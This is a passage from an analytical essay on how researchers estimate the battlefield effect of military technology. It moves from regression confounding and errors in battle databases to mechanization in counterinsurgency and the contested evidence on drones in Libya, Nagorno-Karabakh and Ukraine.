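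Technology is hard to measure in datasets of battles and wars. Researchers have used rough substitutes such as the year in which an army's main weapons entered service, the state's military spending per soldier, and the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. Spending per soldier, for instance, also covers wages and training, so it mixes technology with skill.

A simple regression has the form

outcome = a + b × technology + c × training + d × numbers + error

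A program finds the values of a, b, c and d that fit the rows best. The coefficient b is the average difference in outcome between armies that differ by one unit of technology but have the same training and numbers. It measures the effect of technology only if the table includes every important confounder.

Suppose a researcher has data on 100 battles. In 50 of them the army had new tanks, and 40 of those armies were well trained. In the other 50 the army had old tanks, and only 10 were well trained. Well-trained armies win 70 per cent of the time and poorly trained ones 30 per cent, whatever tanks they have. On average, the armies with new tanks win 31 battles and the others win 19. The new tanks seem to add 24 percentage points to the chance of winning, although they have no effect. If the regression controls for training, it compares armies that had the same training, and the false effect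 disappears.

Even specialists can overlook that the size of a coefficient depends on its units. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies tend to win their wars. Desch, in *Democracy and Victory*, reran their 197-row regression and concluded that democracy has one of the smallest effects of any factor. For a state that starts a war, one extra point of democracy raises the chance of victory by about 2.7 percentage points, while one extra unit of military and industrial capability raises it by 148 percentage points. But these units are very different, because capability is a share that runs from none to all over a single unit, while the democracy scale has 21 points. Democracy's effect in this regression is not negligible, since ten points of democracy raise the chance of victory roughly as much as 18 percentage points of capability.

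### The databases and their errors

The best-known battle database comes from Trevor Dupuy's research organization, HERO. HERO compiled data for the US Army on 600 land battles between 1600 and 1973, according to its successor, the Dupuy Institute. The data included troop numbers and casualties, as well as judgements about factors such as leadership.

The Army then picked eight battles at random and asked four military history institutions to check them. Desch reports that the reviewers judged 106 of 159 entries wrong, 29 questionable and 24 correct. HERO and the Army revised the data, but when HERO's successor compared 1,196 entries that appeared in both versions, 500 were different. A former manager of the Army's project expected error rates of 5 to 30 per cent even with the best efforts.

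Reiter and Stam, who also used these data, answered that errors should do little harm across so many cases unless they were biased. Random errors in a numerical outcome do mainly make estimates less precise, but random errors in a confounder can also bias them. If one in five entries for training in the example above is randomly wrong, the regression still attributes about 18 of the 24 points to the useless new tanks. This happens because many armies listed as poorly trained were in fact well trained, and these were more likely to have new tanks than the armies that really were poorly trained.

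Another problem is that the people who judged leadership and morale knew who had won. It is hard to rate a defeated general's leadership without being influenced by the defeat. A regression may then show a link between good leadership and victory partly because generals were rated more highly for having won.

Dupuy deliberately calculates his own measure of fighting quality from the battle's result. In *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997), he compares an army's performance with what its numbers, weapons and position would predict, and counts the difference as quality. At Antietam in 1862, 89,000 Union soldiers attacked 39,000 Confederates under Robert E. Lee. After allowing for the advantage of defending, Dupuy estimates that the Confederates should have had 0.71 times the Union's combat power. From the result, he calculates that they had 1.16 times, so he puts their relative effectiveness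 at 1.16 ÷ 0.71, or 1.63. He assumes the soldiers on both sides were equally good and credits Lee with the difference.

But the leftover contains everything the formula missed, including luck. The figure of 0.71 implies that defending multiplied Lee's strength by about 1.6. If the true multiplier was 2.7, his whole advantage disappears. Comparisons between a technology and this kind of "quality" also tend to find that quality matters more, because any effect of technology that the formula misses is counted as quality.

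Uneven coverage is another weakness. Biddle used a cleaned version of the HERO data that has 381 battles from the twentieth century. These battles come from only 18 of that century's 46 wars between states. The United States, Israel or Germany fought in 85 per cent of them, and one battle is from the Vietnam War.

The Correlates of War project, begun in the 1960s, covers wars since 1816 much more evenly. It records each state's total casualties in a war but not who inflicted them, so it can't be used to calculate a separate loss-exchange ratio for each ally. *Measuring Military Effectiveness* (Cochran and Long, 2017) filled part of this gap with data on battle casualties in wars with more than two participants. The political scientist Jason Lyall built Project Mars for his book *Divided Armies* (2020). It covers 250 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including many outside Europe that older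 lists had left out.

### Material strength against force employment

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, used data on battles from 1600 to 1973 to study how material and human factors produce victory. They found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period, contrary to the recent emphasis on technology. Leadership, morale and surprise also remained important, though their ratings are the most likely to have been affected by hindsight.

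An older analysis that the Dupuy Institute has republished found that force ratios did not predict success well in either of two collections of battles. Larger forces may still help. Commanders often gather them to attack strong positions, so a simple count of who won hides the benefit of numbers. A regression that accounts for the defender's position can detect some of that benefit.

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) extends his argument about the Gulf War, that better weapons mainly hurt armies that fight badly, to the whole period since 1900. Its central idea is the "modern system", which protects soldiers from modern firepower by combining cover, dispersion, suppressive fire and independent movement by small units with reserves and defence in depth. Biddle tested his theory with three historical battles, statistics and simulation, and Owens (2006), in *Transformation*, reports that it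 did better than explanations based on numbers or technology in every test. The databases had no column for the modern system, so the statistical test was indirect and looked for patterns that the theory implies, such as a widening gap between armies that use the system and those that don't.

Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the idea more directly in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012). They coded how fully each side used the modern system in the decisive battles of past wars, and found that the side using more of it was more likely to win. This is better evidence, but they knew how each war had ended when they chose its decisive battles. A losing army also finds it harder to keep reserves and coordinate its units, so poor use of the system may be partly a result of defeat.

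Other researchers studied what makes armies fight well. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long found that education and skills, good relations between soldiers and politicians, and a Western cultural background accounted for the apparent advantage of democracies. Using the same battles, Michael Beckley then argued in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) that economic development accounted for most of the advantages attributed to these factors.

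This disagreement is hard to settle because wealth, education, democracy and modern weapons tend to go together. Separating their effects requires battles fought by poor states with excellent weapons, or by rich states with bad training. The data contain few such battles, so a single country can change the result. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) finds that the link between democracy and victory depends on whether Israel counts as a Western democracy. It also finds that relative military capability is the strongest and most consistent predictor of who wins a war.

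That result seems to contradict Biddle because the two explain different outcomes. By Dupuy's figures, every 100 German soldiers on the southern side of the Battle of Kursk in 1943 inflicted 5.8 casualties a day, while every 100 Soviet soldiers inflicted 1.2. The German offensive still failed, because the Soviets had far more men and reserves. Kursk would therefore be evidence for the importance of German skill in a regression on casualties, but for the importance of Soviet numbers in a regression on victories.

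Spending per soldier shows the same difference. It has no clear effect on who wins a war in the regression that Desch reran. But when Cochran and Long used casualties instead of victory as the outcome, states that spent more per soldier did better. Better equipment and training may well save lives without often changing who wins.

### Armoured vehicles against insurgents

*Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) claims that mechanization made armies worse at defeating guerrillas. It covers 286 wars between states and guerrillas from 1800 to 2005. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. The win rate of other states fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

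Lyall and Wilson argue that motor vehicles made armies worse at fighting insurgents. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from local people, often by force, and got to know them in the process. A mechanized army brings its supplies from abroad, lives on large bases and drives past the villagers. It can't tell insurgents from civilians, so it punishes the wrong people and pushes them to support the insurgents.

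The drop after 1918 is weak evidence for this, since nationalism and the end of colonial rule could also explain it. Lyall and Wilson's better test compares 167 wars fought after 1917. They calculated each state's number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before the war, and sorted the results into four levels. The least mechanized armies had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle and the most mechanized had between 11 and 108.

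In Lyall and Wilson's main regression for this period, the coefficient on mechanization is −0.30. In this kind of model, each step up the scale multiplies the odds of a better result for the state by e^−0.30, or 0.74. Three steps multiply them by about 0.41, so a state's chance of winning would fall from one in three to about one in six. The table gives Lyall and Wilson's own estimates of this and other effects.

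| Change | Change in the state's chance of winning | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| From least to most mechanized, 1918–2005 | −50% | −89% to −7% |
| From least to most mechanized, 1945–2005 | −61% | −116% to −3% |
| State uses more than 25 helicopters, 1945–2005 | −58% | −92% to −22% |
| State is a foreign occupier | −59% | −86% to −27% |
| Insurgents have both foreign aid and a refuge abroad | −87% | −119% to −52% |

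The interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. A chance cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so the limits of −116 and −119 are artifacts of the calculation. The intervals for mechanization run from a tiny effect to near-certain defeat. Mechanization is probably associated with losing, but the strength of the association is very uncertain.

The correlation Lyall and Wilson found between vehicles and defeats holds when they compare only wars of the same decade, so it isn't just a sign that both became more common over time. Mechanization also has almost no correlation with national capability, and some of the most mechanized armies belong to poor countries such as Yemen and Angola, so vehicles are not simply a mark of wealth or power.

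The measure also covers a state's whole army rather than just the troops it sent to fight, and it counts a scout car the same as a heavy tank. States that used helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. This result is even harder to interpret, because governments send helicopters to large and difficult wars, which they are more likely to lose anyway.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had about ten soldiers per vehicle and the 101st Air Assault Division about 68. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The task force built around the 4th had 35,000 soldiers but averaged 169 a day, mostly in vehicles. Lyall and Wilson judged the 101st a relative success and the 4th a relative failure.

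The patrols fit the study's explanation well, but the two divisions had different tasks. The 4th was responsible for Saddam Hussein's home region, while the 101st had friendly Kurdish forces in its area. The 101st, the more successful division, also had 161 helicopters to the 4th's 96, which made it the more mechanized of the two by the study's other measure. A national army with 68 soldiers per vehicle would be in the most mechanized quarter of the study's scale. The comparison may be better evidence that foot patrols help than that owning vehicles does harm.

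### The dispute since 2009

According to Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines* (2023), later work by Caverley and Sechser (2017) qualified the finding, while Smith and Toronto (2010) rejected it. Mehrl studied deliberate killings of civilians between 1989 and 2016, comparing different years of the same conflict. This removes the effect of anything that stays the same throughout a conflict, such as terrain.

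Government armoured vehicles had no clear effect on how many civilians government forces killed, but rebels killed more civilians when the government had more vehicles. Going from almost no vehicles to a level near the top of the range was associated with about 190 more rebel killings of civilians a year in one version of the regression and 590 in another. Mehrl suggests that vehicles make the government stronger in battle, and weakened rebels then turn to coercing civilians. If so, armoured vehicles help an army fight even if they also leave it with less information. The explanation is plausible, but the regression doesn't measure either step.

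The two versions of the estimate differ in their control variables, which are added to account for possible confounders. Mehrl warns against adding too many. If tanks make a war shorter, a regression that compares only wars of equal length hides part of the tanks' effect, and controlling for consequences like this can make a weapon look useless. Leaving out a confounder can also distort the estimate by making a weapon look too effective. Researchers often disagree about whether a variable is a confounder or a consequence.

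Finer data can avoid some of these problems. Van Wie and Walden (2023), in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint*, asked whether mechanized ground units caused more accidental civilian casualties in Iraq. For each Iraqi district and month from 2004 to 2008, they recorded how mechanized the American and British battalions there were. Units rotated on a schedule, so the same district might have tanks one year and foot soldiers the next. This comes closer to a natural experiment than any comparison of whole countries.

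One study found that mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties. In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie explains that a crew behind armour has time to check a target, while soldiers in the open have to fire back at once. Commanders may have sent heavy units to the most violent places, but that would tend to raise the number of civilian casualties those units caused, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

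Van Wie and Walden's other study suggests that the dispute left out force employment, or how an army uses its soldiers and equipment. An American armoured brigade arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when the city had close to 100 insurgent attacks a day. It used its tanks to clear districts, then set up 12 outposts and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Ramadi is a single case, and local tribal leaders were turning against the insurgents at the same time. But it shows that soldiers in a mechanized army can leave their vehicles and work on foot, which a national count of soldiers per vehicle doesn't measure.

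### Wars that never enter the data

Weapons also affect which wars take place. If a new missile is so good that most enemies give in when threatened with it, those successes don't appear in a dataset of wars. The wars that do occur are against enemies with some reason to think they could cope, such as mountains or a powerful ally. A regression on these wars would underestimate the missile's effect.

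The opposite error is also possible. If governments start wars mainly when they expect to win, and buy new weapons in preparation, the weapons will be correlated with victories that careful timing would have brought anyway. Reiter and Stam think elected leaders are especially careful to start only wars they expect to win. Desch doubts this, since defeated dictators often face exile or death and have at least as much reason for caution.

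This problem also affects studies of insurgencies. Rebels who face tanks have good reason to avoid open battle and turn to guerrilla war. Lyall and Wilson's data include only guerrilla wars, so they would not count an army's success in using tanks to deter or quickly crush conventional uprisings. Such an army would appear in the data only when it fought the rebels best able to survive.

### Estimating the effect of one new weapon

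A new weapon has usually been used in few battles. If an army wins seven of its first ten battles with one, its underlying chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. Ten battles in one war also provide less evidence than ten battles in ten wars, because the same commanders, enemy and terrain affect them all. The Iraqi data provide more observations by using districts and months instead of battles. Geolocated video and satellite images from current wars could supply many more, but only if they also record where the weapon was absent and where it was used and failed.

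Analysts can instead add older weapons to the sample, but they then get an average over weapons that may have little in common. Suppose past innovations raised an army's chance of winning by an average of five percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points across innovations. About two-thirds of the innovations would then have changed the chance of winning by somewhere between a 10-point loss and a 20-point gain. Data on more battles would make the estimate of the average more precise, but would not narrow the range of likely effects for the next weapon.

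An average can still correct exaggerated expectations. Someone who predicts that a new weapon will raise an army's chance of winning by 50 percentage points should be able to explain why it will do so much better than nearly all earlier ones. That explanation must rest on evidence about the weapon itself, such as how often it hits an enemy who expects it.

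## Drones from Nagorno-Karabakh to Ukraine

In recent years, people have made such predictions most often about aerial drones. Armies have used them in several wars, against both prepared and unprepared enemies.

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan that Armenians had controlled since 1994, and won in 44 days. Its Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones fired small guided bombs, while its Israeli-made loitering munitions circled over the front and crashed into targets. Azerbaijan's government released many videos of the hits. Commentators called the drones a "magic bullet", and one study concluded that the war had been won primarily by robots. A German defence institute warned that Germany's army would hardly have stood a chance against such an opponent.

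### Hiding and finding

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They extended Biddle's theory of how soldiers survive modern firepower to air warfare. In their view, air forces have faced the same problem since the 1960s, when radar and guided missiles became able to hit most things they could detect. Since then, each side has had to find the other while staying hidden.

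A radar has to send out signals to find an aircraft, and those signals give away its position, so its crew has to keep it off for long periods, move it often and rely on warnings from other radars further back. An aircraft has no cover and stands out against the sky, so its commanders have to learn where the radars are, jam or deceive them, and plan a route through gaps in their coverage. Drones face the same problem. According to this theory, they succeed only when the side flying them is much better than the defender at hiding its own forces and finding the enemy's.

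If drones have revolutionized war, they should get through air defences without heavy losses and make close combat unnecessary. Because drones are cheap and simple, they should also help weaker armies most. Calcara and colleagues checked these predictions against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They relied mostly on news reports and open-source assessments, which they admit can be inaccurate or biased for recent wars.

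### One drone in three wars

In April 2019 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled eastern Libya, attacked the internationally recognized government in Tripoli. Turkey sent the government 12 TB2 drones between May and July. Haftar's forces had Russian-made Pantsir air defence vehicles from the United Arab Emirates, and within a few months they had forced the drones out of the air. In November Turkey added anti-aircraft missile batteries and a powerful jamming system called Koral. Koral jammed Haftar's radars, the government's drones began hitting targets again, and the siege of Tripoli had ended by June 2020.

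Drones achieved little without jammers but a lot with them, which suggests an interaction between the two. But nobody observed the jammers and missiles without the drones, so their effect alone is unknown. Turkey also sent frigates and Syrian fighters, which may explain much of the government's recovery. The number of fighters grew from about 1,000 in January 2020 to about 15,000 that summer.

The government lost 22 of its 24 drones, which Calcara and colleagues treat as evidence that drones do not get through good defences. But 16 of those losses came in the first half of 2020, while the government was winning. A commander can accept losses of uncrewed aircraft that would be intolerable if they had pilots aboard. The high loss rate therefore shows that the defences worked, but not that the drones did no useful damage.

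In early 2020 Turkey used the same drones and jammers against the Syrian army in Idlib province. The drones attacked targets and also passed their locations to artillery. Turkey also located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, but it lost this advantage when the Syrians stopped using phones and sent their orders on paper. Syrian crews with Russian short-range air-defense systems shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days.

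Azerbaijan faced a much easier opponent. Most Armenian air defences were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small targets or reach the height at which TB2s flew. Azerbaijan flew old An-2 propeller planes towards them by remote control. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to engage these decoys, they revealed their positions to loitering munitions and other missiles. Drones destroyed about 60 air defence systems in the first phase of the war, while Armenia shot down only two TB2s, according to open-source counts. The better Russian jammers and missiles that later brought down more drones were few and arrived too late.

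The TB2 drone did badly in Libya in 2019 and very well in Nagorno-Karabakh a year later. The drone alone cannot explain the difference, so having it was not enough to win.

Calcara and colleagues are less convincing on whether drones help the weaker side. In 2020 Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence and Armenia $638 million, so drones helped the richer side there. But in Libya the Tripoli government was the weaker side until Turkey rescued it, and afterwards its drones helped it win. Drones helped the weaker side in that case only if Turkey's strength is not counted as the government's own.

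Close combat still mattered in Nagorno-Karabakh. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to the city of Shusha. Fog had grounded the drones by the time the soldiers attacked, and they fought about 2,000 Armenian troops in the streets with rocket launchers and anti-tank missiles. Armenia accepted defeat after the city fell. Azerbaijan won this important fight with no drones overhead, but that does not show it could have won the war without them. Drones had by then been destroying Armenian tanks and guns for six weeks, which probably helped the infantry get that far. Tanks may have helped the Allies in the same way in August 1918.

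### Azerbaijan's two wars

Armenia had won the first war over the region, from 1991 to 1994. *Technological determinism or strategic advantage?*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, compares the two wars. Azerbaijan had more troops and weapons in both. In the first, it also had a fairly large air force, while Armenia had practically none and only limited air defences. Azerbaijan's material advantage was not enough to win that war.

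The article attributes the reversal mainly to politics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Armenia already had a stable new leadership and local defence units. It also had many experienced officers, because Armenians had held important posts in the Soviet army while Azerbaijanis had mostly done non-combat work. In Azerbaijan, rival factions fought for power, and each major defeat brought down a leader. By 2020, Azerbaijan had a firmly established authoritarian government, while Armenia was in a power struggle that had followed its 2018 revolution and spread to the army and the diplomatic service.

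Oil money also shifted the military balance toward Azerbaijan. Its military budget rose from $213 million in 2003 to $2.33 billion in 2015, while Armenia's rose from $168 million to $461 million. Thousands of Azerbaijani soldiers and officers trained at Turkish military academies.

The comparison between the two Nagorno-Karabakh wars is good evidence against the idea that the better-equipped side always wins. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of drones, because Azerbaijan had none in the first war and almost everything else also changed between the wars. Turkey supplied both the TB2 drones and much of the training, so their effects are hard to separate.

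The fighting of April 2016 is a closer comparison. Azerbaijan attacked along the whole front but took only a few positions in four days of fighting. It already had a stable government, oil money and years of Turkish training, so these can't fully explain why it did so much better in 2020. By then, among other changes, Armenia's politics had shifted and Azerbaijan had acquired TB2s, with Turkish advisers to help use them. This makes it more likely that drones were necessary for such a quick victory in 2020. But the 2016 attack was probably limited, and nobody knows what Azerbaijan would have gained if it had continued for six weeks.

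The article mentions another case that supports the theory of hiding and finding. In 2018, Kurdish fighters in the Syrian district of Afrin held out for 66 days against a Turkish offensive that used aircraft and drones. They had no heavy weapons and lost fewer people than the Armenians lost in 44 days. Small groups on foot are harder to find from the air than tanks and guns. But the attackers and the terrain also differed, so the lack of heavy weapons may explain only part of the contrast.

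### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

Calcara and colleagues studied only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms. Much smaller drones have become more important in Ukraine since the early months of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries an explosive charge and can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Its operator uses live video from its camera to steer it into a vehicle or a soldier.

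People often say that drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of the casualties in Ukraine, up from under 10 per cent in 2022. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, gives both figures, citing a November 2025 interview with one Ukrainian captain who commanded a drone platoon. It does not specify whose casualties these are. It also gives the 70 to 80 per cent range, from the same interview, as the share of "all combat in selected sectors" that drones lead.

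The captain may well be right about what he has seen, but he probably had no records of what caused soldiers' wounds along the whole front in 2022, especially on the Russian side. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) repeated the figures later the same month and attributed them to the institute's report, presenting an officer's estimate as a research finding.

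The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence agency, also gives a range of 70 to 80 per cent. It applies the range to the killed and wounded of both armies but cites no data. The bureau may have made its own estimate, or it may also have relied on Ukrainian officers, in which case the two reports are not independent evidence.

Ukrainian officials publish higher numbers, but some of these measure attacks rather than casualties. For example, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones made 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but many drones miss or hit equipment.

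*Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news agency ArmyInform, makes a more useful claim. It puts Russian casualties from drones at 302,000 between January and late October 2026, or about 30,500 a month. If total Russian casualties averaged 35,000 a month over the year, roughly RUSI's figure for November, drones caused about 87 per cent of them. But if the average was nearer 30,000, as it may have been in the quieter months, the claim is impossible, because drones would have caused more casualties than Russia suffered in total.

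Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, use a stricter count that includes only losses verified in Delta, the army's battlefield software (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). They counted 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded in the first five days of October 2026. At that pace the branch would cause about 16,000 casualties a month, a little under half of all Russian losses on RUSI's figure. Ordinary brigades also have drone crews, so a drone share of 70 or 80 per cent of Russian casualties in 2026 is believable.

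Even the verified count is biased towards drones because they film their own hits. Counts from video were similarly biased towards the Javelin in 2022. Ukrainian drone units also have an incentive to claim hits, since they earn points for verified ones and can exchange the points for equipment. Two crews may both claim the same soldier if one wounded him and the other killed him.

### What hospital records can show

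Surgeons can in principle check these figures, because they see the wounded regardless of who caused the injuries. So far their studies neither confirm nor contradict the 70 to 80 per cent. A 2026 review of research on blast wounds, *Pattern of blast injuries*, found only a few studies from Ukraine and Gaza, which gave little detail on how the explosions happened. One of these studies found that Ukrainian soldiers were most often wounded in the limbs, face, neck and head, and that their wounds were more extensive than those from Iraq and Afghanistan. Drones, shells and mines could all produce this pattern.

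Analysts can't easily tell from a metal fragment what carried it. *War's youngest victims*, a study of injured children in the Kharkiv region, combined blast and shelling injuries into one category because data collectors found them hard to tell apart. Wounded soldiers can often tell a doctor what hit them, since an FPV drone makes a distinctive noise, but soldiers who were killed can't give that account.

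*Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, quotes commanders who say that up to 70 per cent of Russian casualties are now deaths. In most earlier wars the wounded outnumbered the dead. If drones kill a larger share of the people they hit than shells do, partly because a second drone can follow the first, hospital records will understate the drones' share of casualties.

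The chief doctor of a Ukrainian military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation now took more than three days on average, because drones attack the vehicles. Some soldiers must therefore be dying of shell or mine wounds that they would have survived in 2022. If a shell caused the wound, both the shell and the drones that delayed evacuation are but-for causes of the death, but a table of casualties by weapon would count it only under shells.

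### What a casualty share leaves out

Even if drones' share of casualties did rise from under 10 to 80 per cent, this would not show how much drones had increased casualties, because their share also rises when other weapons cause fewer. Suppose a brigade inflicts 100 casualties a week, 80 with artillery and 20 with drones. It then runs short of shells and brings in more drones, so that artillery causes 15 casualties a week and drones cause 60. The drones' share has risen from 20 to 80 per cent, but the brigade's total has fallen from 100 to 75.

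In the winter of 2023–24, American aid stalled in Congress and Ukrainian gunners had far fewer shells than the Russians. Ukrainian units turned to FPV drones partly because they had drones and lacked shells. Without drones, they would probably have inflicted few casualties, so most of the casualties drones caused in that period were ones Russia would not otherwise have suffered. When shells are plentiful, drones add fewer casualties because artillery would hit some of the same soldiers anyway.

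Other weapons make drones more effective. A minefield can stop a column of vehicles long enough for drones to hit them one by one, and artillery can keep infantry in a trench until a drone arrives. A casualty table lists these losses under drones, although the vehicles might have got through without the mines. Drone crews also depend on infantry to hold the ground they fly from. Радіо Свобода, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, reports in *Сили безпілотних систем* ("Unmanned Systems Forces") that Ukraine's drone branch has 2.5 per cent of the army's personnel and is credited with 35 per cent of the targets hit. Doubling the branch by taking soldiers out of the trenches would be unlikely to double the number of hits.

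The share omits much of what drones do. Both armies use them to find targets for artillery and correct its fire, as the Constitution Protection Bureau notes. If a shell then kills someone, the death is attributed to artillery. Drones also prevent attacks. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters that his crew keeps its T-72 hidden under netting and uses it as a fixed gun, because drones would hit it in any open field. Lists of losses don't record attacks that never happened, yet preventing them may be the most important effect drones have had on armoured forces.

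Drones' share of casualties may therefore overstate or understate their effect, and nobody has the data to say which. The safest conclusion is that by 2025 drones had made attacking in Ukraine much more dangerous.

### Two readings of 2026

Russia advanced slowly throughout 2025, then largely stalled in the first half of 2026. Many commentators credited Ukrainian drones. In April, RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that Ukrainian drones were changing the war's course. It counted more than 350 medium-range strikes in March, including 143 on supply sites and 52 on command posts. According to a Russian blogger it cited, Russia's defence minister had told Vladimir Putin that Ukraine had a significant technological advantage in drones.

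The fullest version of this account is the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (May 2026). By the Ukrainian defence ministry's count, Russia had 35,203 soldiers killed or seriously wounded in April. It took 141 square kilometres that month, which works out to about 250 casualties per square kilometre. For a rough comparison, the Latvian bureau puts Russian casualties in 2025 at over 25,000 a month and Russia's gains that year at 0.4 to 0.7 per cent of Ukraine, or about 200 to 350 square kilometres a month. That is roughly 70 to 125 casualties per square kilometre. Russian casualties per square kilometre therefore seem to have risen a great deal, although the figures come from different sources and one spring month is a poor match for a whole year.

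The Kyiv Independent gives several reasons for this. Russian units had lost access to Starlink. Ukrainian troops had learned to stop the small groups that Russia sent to slip through their lines. Russia's new drone branch had recruited only 16 per cent of the students it wanted over four months, and centralizing the drone crews had left ordinary brigades with fewer of their own. The price of a 50-kilometre spool of the fibre-optic cable on which many Russian drones depend had risen from about $300 to $2,500. Most of these reasons concern recruiting, organization, tactics and supply rather than differences in the drones themselves, so even the case for a "drone advantage" is largely about how well each army used similar machines.

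In November, the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2026) published *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war*, which examined Operation Vivaldi, a successful Ukrainian offensive north of Sloviansk. Ukrainian commanders said that preparations had begun in May. For months their forces cut off supplies to the Russian drone operators and jamming crews behind the front, and then small assault groups infiltrated the weakened defences. They advanced 10 to 15 kilometres, which Meduza calls typical for this stage of the war. The Russians had used similar methods near Dobropillia. The Ukrainian soldiers credit a new tactic, which they are keeping secret, but Meduza saw nothing unusual in the videos.

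RUSI's analysis in November 2026 is more hopeful for Ukraine but stresses many of the same factors. Russia was losing more soldiers than it recruited, and its forces were on course to shrink for the first year since 2022. RUSI thinks larger Ukrainian gains will depend on building up reserves and on better coordination between ground troops and the separate drone forces. It does not expect more drones alone to be enough.

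In a related argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, Biddle pointed out that loss rates in Ukraine were not extraordinary by the standards of the world wars, and that armies had both advanced quickly and failed in offensives with much the same weapons. He concluded that force employment still explained most of the difference in results. That was a reasonable reading of the war's first 18 months, when artillery still caused most casualties. It is weaker evidence about 2026, after the number of small drones had grown enormously.

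The two readings partly concern different levels of outcome. Drones could have stopped the Russian advance, a large effect on a campaign, without enabling either army to break through. The real disagreement is about whether Russia would have kept advancing in 2026 if Ukraine had lost its drone advantage but kept its improved tactics, and Russia had still been short of men.

### Comparing two armies that both have drones

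Russia and Ukraine both have millions of drones, so the mere presence of drones cannot explain why one army does better than the other, though it can help explain what the two have in common. Soldiers on both sides move in twos and threes, hide their vehicles and rarely advance more than a few kilometres at a time, and drones are the most obvious cause. Rifles and railways had a similar effect on the armies of 1914.

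To explain who is winning, an analyst has to compare the quantity and quality of each side's drones and crews, and the balance has changed over time. Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had closed the gap with Ukraine in 2025, which he thought partly explained its gains that year. In January 2026 Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian supply lines with drones that carried Starlink terminals, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). The terminals stopped working in February, the gap opened again, and Russia's spring offensive achieved little. The front moved with the balance of drones in both directions, which is better evidence that drones affected the fighting than a single change would be.

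But Russian manpower changed over the same period. Lee also said that Russian tactics rely on having many more soldiers than the enemy, so a shortage of troops could have stalled the offensive regardless of any change in the drones.

Drones also helped cause the shortage, because they inflicted most of the casualties that produced it. Comparing only months with equal Russian manpower would hide this part of their effect, as with Mehrl's example of tanks that shorten wars, while ignoring manpower would credit drones with the consequences of poor recruiting. The best approach is to separate the soldiers Russia lost from those it failed to recruit, which requires reliable Russian figures for both.

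### Evidence that would separate the readings

Weather is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. RUSI expected the Russians to make some progress in late November as worse weather hampered Ukrainian drones. Fog is a poor test because it also hides attackers from machine-gunners, and commanders may wait for it. Strong wind on a clear day is a better test because it grounds many small drones but soldiers can still see. If Russian troops regularly gained more ground on clear, windy days than on clear, calm ones, drones were probably holding them back. If wind made no difference, analysts should give more credit to mines, artillery and infantry. The test would miss slower effects, such as those of a drone strike on a depot the week before.

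Analysts could also use transfers of drone units in a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing how outcomes changed in sectors that gained, lost or kept an experienced crew. Commanders tend to send their best crews where the danger is greatest, so transfers largely unrelated to the fighting, such as scheduled rests, would give the least biased estimates.

If the second reading is right, Ukrainian corps with similar numbers of drones should have quite different results, depending on how well they coordinate them with infantry and artillery. RUSI noticed in November that only some formations were becoming able to do this. If those formations gained ground while equally well-supplied neighbours did not, force employment would be the better explanation. If gains mostly followed the number of drones and trained crews, regardless of coordination, the first reading would look stronger.

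Better casualty records would be harder to get but more conclusive. They would need to show, for a random sample of the killed and wounded, which weapon hit each person first, what had detected them, what had stopped them from moving and how long they had waited for evacuation. Ukraine could collect much of this for its own soldiers now. For the Russian side, analysts will probably have to wait for archives to open, as they did after 1945 and after the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

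## Why a past effect may not recur, and how earlier forecasts did

Even if the archives open and analysts establish exactly how much drones contributed to the fighting in 2026, they would still not know how much drones will contribute to the next war. An attribution describes a weapon's effect against one enemy at one time. By the next war, that enemy may have found a countermeasure, other armies may have bought the weapon, and the new opponent may be much better or worse at fighting than the last.

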